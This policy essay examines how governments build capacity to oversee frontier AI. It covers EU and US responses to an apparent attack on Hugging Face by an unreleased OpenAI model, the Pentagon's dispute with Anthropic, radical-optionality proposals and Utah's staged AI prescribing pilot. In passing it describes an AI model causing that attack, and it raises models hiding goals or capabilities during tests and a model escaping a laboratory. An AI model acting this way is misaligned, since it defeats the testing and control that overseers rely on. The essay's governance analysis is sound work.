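In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Ana-Maria Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Its case would face a legal obstacle, because the AI Act exempts research and the incidents happened during testing. But people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the companies might still have failed to properly assess the risks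 of their internal research.

Enforcement also strains diplomatic relations. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and threatened it with "a very big price". Soares quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French nonprofit, as saying that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. During those months, officials had to decide how firmly to treat two American companies.

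#### What the United States did

The White House had also ordered work on the American framework for testing frontier models before the attack, in early June. Officials previewed the framework to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies on August 4. Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell reports in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) that the reviews were voluntary and exempted open-weight models, though officials were considering including them.

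The June order gave no role to the government's own AI testing body, as Axios' *AI+ Government* reported. A White House spokesperson replied that many agencies were working together to carry out the president's AI plans.

Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, defended the approach after the attack. According to CyberScoop, he argued that a network of contacts between government and industry can adapt to a breach as it happens, whereas officials writing rules in advance would be working "in a vacuum". His argument has some merit for cyberattacks, where defenders need to share information within hours. But such a network can respond only to what its members notice and report, and nobody outside OpenAI could have counted the agents until the company opened its records to investigators.

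| Measure | Under way before the attack? | What it had added by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU enforcement powers | Yes, set in 2024 | Legal authority, but not because of the attack |
| About 40 more AI Office posts | Unclear | No staff yet; posts expected in 2027 |
| EU requests for information | No | First use of existing authority on these incidents |
| Formal EU investigations | No | None opened |
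| US testing framework | Yes, ordered in June | Voluntary reviews |
| September accord with six companies | No | Promises without penalties |
| US bills on frontier AI | Partly | None passed |
| Budget of the US testing body | A request for more money, yes | Still $10 million a year |

More than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, the attack had led to a good deal of activity but had not clearly added staff, money or legal authority in Brussels or Washington. This is weak evidence about the effect a deadly incident would have, but it shows that a frightening event can dominate discussion for months without a testing body growing.

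### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government acted much more forcefully when it wanted something from an AI company. After Anthropic asked the Pentagon not to use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets it exclude a supplier from defense work.

The government has a serious argument that a private company has no mandate to veto a lawful military operation, because elected leaders and the law decide what a military may do. A supplier that can change its model's behavior might also do so during a war, when commanders have no time to replace it. Two of three appeals judges found that concern persuasive and upheld the designation in September.

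The California ruling a month earlier concerned a different law. It found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation. The two rulings can both stand, because a real security concern doesn't entitle the government to punish a company for what it says. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the September ruling was still in effect in mid-November.

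The argument about coups gives some support to both Anthropic's critics and its supporters. In the uses Anthropic wanted to exclude, AI could replace people who might refuse an order, so the company's restrictions could serve as a check on government. But a company that decides which government orders its AI will follow also holds a great deal of power, and voters can't remove its executives. Legislation on military AI and surveillance could provide a similar check with more democratic authority.

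The dispute also shows that state capacity can be very uneven. The Pentagon had the legal authority and large procurement budget it needed to exclude a supplier, and it could do so without knowing whether Claude had hidden goals. In June, the administration also barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, an episode that the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) calls chaotic. A government can take both steps while its testing body has no permanent head and can see companies' models only with their consent.

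Coercion of this kind could make safety testing harder. A company that expects officials to use information against it has a reason to share less, and the US testing body has no legal right to see the company's models. So far the dispute has not ended cooperation. When Anthropic found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet, it told the US government before telling the public.

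## What governments can build before the need is certain

In an emergency, a government mostly has to work with the staff, information and legal powers it already has. Winter and Bullock's strategy for transformative AI, which they call radical optionality, is a response to this. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but spend heavily on becoming able to regulate well, in case that becomes necessary. Winter and Bullock start from four assumptions:

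1. There is a real possibility that transformative AI will arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, or how best to manage its benefits and risks.
3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will need some government oversight.
4. Building the capacity to oversee it takes years.

They defend the third assumption by noting that even people who dislike regulation don't want just anyone to be free to buy nuclear weapons. The fourth assumption matters most here, and the evidence for it is stronger for legal powers than for staff. The EU needed more than five years to make and begin enforcing its rules on general-purpose models, while Britain set up a respected testing institute within a year.

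People also tend to notice exponential growth late. Winter and Bullock recall that the International Energy Agency spent over a decade predicting that the growth of solar power would level off or fall, while the industry kept growing by about 25 percent a year. If the danger from AI doubles every six months, a threat that is obvious today was a quarter as large a year ago, when an agency would have had to start hiring to be ready now.

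### What to build

Some of Winter and Bullock's measures help officials notice danger sooner. One is a requirement that companies send confidential information to an agency. A rule proposed under President Biden would have made developers of the most advanced models report their safety test results and how they protected their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The companies suggested changes but did not object to the basic idea. The government dropped the rule after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

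With such reports on file, an official who decides to act already knows which companies have a dangerous kind of model and how well they guard it. Otherwise the agency must first write a rule to collect the information and learn to store it securely.

Whistleblower protection helps governments learn what companies leave out of their reports. California's SB 53 protects only employees whose job involves catastrophic risks, so an engineer on another team who noticed a danger might not qualify. A bipartisan bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect anyone who told the government about a substantial and specific danger, even if the company had broken no law. That matters because releasing a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos without warning anyone would probably have been legal.

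The other measures save time after officials have decided to act. If an agency can update a law's definitions, officials don't have to ask the legislature for a new law. California's vetoed SB 1047, for example, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, one of the best reasoning models of its time. The final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have changed the threshold fairly quickly, but California would have needed a new bill. Winter and Bullock think legislators added the threshold to reassure small companies, which shows why politicians often prefer a rigid definition.

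Having methods ready saves a testing body time, since a new team has to design tests, find computers and negotiate access. Winter and Bullock would start by giving the US federal testing body a basis in law, a broader mandate and more money.

Hiring takes longest, so they want governments to employ more experts than current work requires. They also suggest a reserve corps of people from industry who could advise the government in an emergency. A reserve would cost much less than permanent staff, but its members would probably work for the companies the government was trying to control.

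Security at AI companies preserves the government's options. If a company finds that an unreleased model is dangerous, it can withhold the model, but that only works if nobody has stolen the weights. Winter and Bullock propose voluntary security standards, with federal grants and contracts limited to companies that meet them.

Together, these measures could save a lot of time. Suppose an unprepared government needs six months to get the power to demand information, nine to recruit testers and get them security clearances, and three to build its tests. If it takes these steps one after another, it is ready in 18 months, and by then a danger that doubles every six months has grown eightfold. If a prepared government needs one month, the danger grows by about 12 percent in that time.

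### What preparation is worth

Suppose preparation costs 1 unit, the chance of a crisis is 10 percent, and a prepared government would prevent 50 units of harm in a crisis. The expected benefit is 10 percent of 50, or 5 units. Preparation would be worthwhile at any chance of a crisis above 2 percent.

In nine cases out of ten, no crisis comes and the government never uses what it built. The calculation already includes this. A homeowner whose house doesn't burn down hasn't made a mistake by buying insurance. But other problems can change the result:

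| Assumption | Expected saving | Expected cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity works when the crisis comes | 5.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Capacity loses 20% of its value a year; any crisis comes after five years | 1.64 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Government spends 0.2 a year for five years to prevent that loss | 5.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Leaders use the capacity in only one crisis out of four | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
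| Capacity decays for five years and leaders use it in half of crises | 0.82 | 1.00 | −0.18 |
| There is a 5% chance of misuse that does 80 units of harm | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.00 |

In this example, maintaining capacity is a much better investment than building it and then neglecting it. Either decay or hesitation alone still leaves a small gain, but the two together can produce a loss. The last row shows that a small chance of serious misuse can cancel the whole benefit. Both the chance of misuse and the harm it would do depend on what the government builds. A team that tests models can do less damage if misused than a power to shut down data centers.

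These numbers are invented, and so are any that a finance ministry could use today. Winter and Bullock avoid the problem by arguing that the stakes are so large that governments should spend an "almost unlimited" amount. They think a measure with a 95 percent chance of being wasted would still be justified many times over. Their argument is a good reason not to worry about the price of a larger testing body, but it doesn't help a government choose between measures. Experts are scarcer than money, so a government that puts them all on one project leaves the others unstaffed.

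### Waiting to regulate and waiting to be able to

In his American Enterprise Institute essay on real options, Rinehart also values flexibility, but he uses the idea to argue against new AI laws. He thinks a government that waits keeps the option of writing a better law once it knows more.

He also warns legislators against hurrying to give companies certainty. Companies often support regulation because clear rules reduce their legal risk. He thinks this helps explain why Meta supports a federal law on children's apps, since a single federal law would be easier to comply with than many state laws. If legislators rush to meet such requests with poorly designed state laws, everyone could end up worse off.

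Rinehart's argument for waiting to regulate doesn't justify delay in building the ability to regulate. An investor who holds an option to open a mine learns little without surveying the land, and can't use the option without money and engineers. Similarly, a government learns little by waiting if companies don't have to tell it anything.

Suppose that, in the example above, strict rules today would prevent the same 50 units of harm in a crisis but reduce the benefits of AI by 10 units. With a 10 percent chance of a crisis, the rules would prevent an expected 5 units of harm, leaving a net loss of 5. Preparation would still have a net gain of 4 compared with doing nothing. So Rinehart could be right that strict rules are premature, and Winter and Bullock could still be right that the government should prepare.

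This comparison assumes that a prepared government would act in time. If it acted too late in half of all crises, preparation would save only 25 units on average, and strict rules would be better if the chance of a crisis were above 36 percent. The case for waiting is therefore weakest for dangers that develop quickly and give little warning, such as a model escaping from a laboratory.

The two kinds of waiting also overlap somewhat, because a reporting requirement is a regulation, though a light one. Rinehart thinks agencies already have plenty of legal tools, but his essay doesn't explain how they would learn about an unreleased model if its developer didn't want to discuss it.

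### Rules that adjust over time

A government can also adopt rules that change as it learns more. Soft law, such as voluntary standards and pledges, is the easiest to change because it doesn't have to be passed. It fails when a company gains a lot by breaking it. Winter and Bullock accept that a group of AI companies might write better safety standards than any government could, but the group could not force a member to follow them when billions of dollars are at stake.

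A rule that expires forces legislators to reconsider it. This works well for exceptional powers, but it can be a weakness in a safety rule, because companies that dislike the rule only have to block its renewal. Passing any law is hard in the United States, where Congress enacted only 27 in 2023. Legislators also commonly make the opposite mistake, renewing a rule repeatedly because nobody wants the blame for ending it.

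Winter and Bullock also suggest rules that take effect only when a specified condition is met. For example, a law could require strict security for any model that can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. Companies would face no burden until such a model existed, and the legislature would not have to act when it did.

Such a rule fails if nobody detects that a model has crossed the threshold. Testers may miss an ability, a company may dispute the result, and a model might hide what it can do. Tests can also come too late. If officials test a company's models every six months and the ability in question doubles every three months, the company's best model could be just below the threshold at one test and its best model at the next could be at almost four times the threshold.

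Governments could instead accredit private evaluators to do most of the work. Bullock (2026) counts this among the proposals that fit with radical optionality, along with stricter liability and rules that require companies to manage risks but let them choose how. Private evaluators can hire faster, pay more and adopt AI tools more easily than agencies can, but they fail if they compete for customers by being lenient. Winter and Bullock point out that the main proposals for private governance all need a capable government office to license the evaluators and remove bad ones, so a government using this design would still have to build expertise.

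### Utah's AI prescribing pilot

Utah is trying a design that combines expiry with conditions. On October 5, 2026, the company Nolla Health began a pilot in which AI diagnoses mild to moderate acne and prescribes creams and other topical treatments. Adults fill in a questionnaire, scan their face with a phone, and receive a treatment plan in about 10 to 15 minutes.

Practicing medicine in Utah normally requires a license. The state's AI office and licensing division agreed to relax the rules for the company Nolla for 12 months (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). Nolla remains liable if its AI harms someone, and it can't use its terms of service to avoid that liability.

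Physician review loosens in three stages, as ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports:

| Stage | Patients | Physician review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterward, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews 10% each month, plus every escalation or side effect | None given |

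To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement between the AI and physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. Stage 3 can't begin before December 28. According to the Utah AI office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a company must report a severe adverse event or critical failure within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription. The state can end an agreement at any time and extend it at most twice, by 12 months each time.

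The exemption in Utah expires, so if officials do nothing, the ordinary licensing rules apply again and Nolla has to persuade the state to let it continue. If a safety rule were set to expire instead, the public would have to persuade legislators to keep the protection.

An earlier pilot suggests that Utah takes the stages seriously. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state medical board asked it to suspend a program in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that the state refused because physicians still approved every renewal. The program was still at that stage in November, more than a year after the agreement began (Tanner, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, 2026). The state had also made the next stage harder to reach by requiring 250 prescriptions for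 each group of medications, rather than 250 in total.

About three months after Doctronic's tool went live, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page listed no serious safety incidents but said the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses that someone could exploit.

The physician Eric Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, criticizes the whole approach, writing that companies define their own benchmarks, persuade regulators to accept them, and study performance only after deployment. He wants national standards and a licensing system like the one for doctors. Utah's office replies that it and the licensing agency must approve every benchmark, and that it checks the key figures in companies' monthly reports. Both can be right, because an office that approves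 a benchmark may still depend on the company to suggest a sensible one.

The state may also have doubts about light review. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law on AI in medicine that the state's AI office posted on November 24. Under the draft, review would not count as meaningful if it covered only a sample of cases or took place after the patient had received the result. Systems without meaningful review could operate only under temporary agreements with the state, so Nolla would need a further change in the law to make its second or third stage permanent.

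#### What the stages can detect

A small trial can miss rare harms. An AI that seriously harmed one patient in 50 would have a 13 percent chance of treating 100 patients without seriously harming any. One that harmed one patient in 500 would have a 37 percent chance of treating 500 without harming any. The monthly sample in stage 3 is also slow to find mistakes that cause no obvious side effect. If the AI makes one such mistake a month, a 10 percent sample will take ten months on average to catch one.

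This is acceptable for acne creams, since most mistakes do little harm and a physician can correct them. Utah's office says it is less willing to test a use of AI when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. By that standard, it should not use this kind of test for an AI that could help start a pandemic. There would also be no physicians to compare the AI with, and 500 uses without a disaster would be almost no evidence of safety.

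Staged release could still work for many ordinary uses of AI in hospitals, banks and government offices. For frontier models, the most useful parts of Utah's design are probably the automatic return to full review and the requirement for written approval. Under the US drug law of 1938, by contrast, a drug was approved automatically if officials took too long.

### Abuse, delay and political will

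People who distrust government worry that an agency with new powers will find reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock can't promise that this won't happen, but they answer that most of their measures produce information and expertise, which are hard to abuse, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. They left out broader emergency powers because a government could use those to punish its opponents. They also want legislators to bar officials from using AI systems that fail tests of whether the systems refuse illegal orders.

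The choice of measures is the stronger part of this answer, because White House supervision is no protection if the White House is the source of the abuse. One reader of Bullock's article commented that the Supreme Court had ruled the previous week that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission, which oversees much of the technology industry, at will. The reader thought this would make it hard to build an expert staff. A testing team that knows how to make a model attack computers could also help its own government carry out such attacks. Still, a government that wants to coerce a company can already use procurement rules and export controls, as the United States did with Anthropic, so keeping testers weak would prevent little abuse.

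Other critics worry that preparation suits AI companies by postponing real rules. The companies support much of this preparation, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for a stronger American testing body. Ministers asked why dangerous models remain unregulated can always reply that the government is building capacity. Bullock expects companies to benefit from capable regulators because sudden public anger might otherwise lead to clumsy rules.

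That may be true, but Winter and Bullock don't specify what evidence should lead governments to regulate. They want governments to be ready if it becomes clear that regulation is needed, and companies will have a strong incentive to argue that it isn't clear yet. Legislators could reduce this problem by writing down beforehand which test results or incidents would bring binding rules into force, but without that commitment the critics have a good point.

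The lack of political will is harder to answer. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that almost nobody publicly opposes more testing, yet people in Washington treated a Senate bill to create a federal evaluation program as a gesture with no serious chance of passing. Congress hasn't raised the federal testing body's $10 million budget, so it is unlikely to spend an almost unlimited amount.

Some preparation needs little money or political effort, though. Protecting whistleblowers costs taxpayers almost nothing, and specialists can draft an emergency bill years before legislators want to vote on it. States also act more readily than Congress. Tanner reports that 22 states had enacted 33 laws on AI in health care by the end of July 2026. But Winter and Bullock think most states can't securely handle detailed reports on frontier models, so state laws can replace only part of what a national government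 would build.

### Which design holds up best

The designs differ in how well they would withstand industry influence, rapid progress in AI, and an emergency:

| Design | Industry influence | Rapid AI progress | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft law | Companies help write it and can ignore it | Easy to revise | Nobody can enforce it |
| Rules that expire | Companies need only block renewal | Reviewed on a fixed date, which may be too late | Good for limiting exceptional powers |
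| Powers triggered by capability | Companies may dispute or influence the tests | Take effect without a new law | Legislators have already chosen the response |
| Accredited private evaluators | May compete to be lenient | Can hire and adapt quickly | Can't stop a model themselves |

Powers triggered by capability seem the best of the four, because legislators can debate them calmly and they take effect without another vote. But they need support from the other designs. Government testers should make the final decision on whether a model has crossed the threshold, even if private evaluators do much of the work. An order to stop a model should expire after a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, unless a court extends it.

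The law should also forbid companies from releasing a frontier model until testers have examined it. If the testing body fell behind, companies would have to wait, which would give them a reason to lobby for a larger testing body, though also for easier tests. When the rules let untested models through, companies instead benefit if the testing body is short of staff.

A rule triggered only by release would miss models that companies use internally. OpenAI had never released the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. The rule would therefore have to apply before a company gives a new model internet access or lets it work on AI research, and officials would need access to the laboratory to know when either was about to happen.
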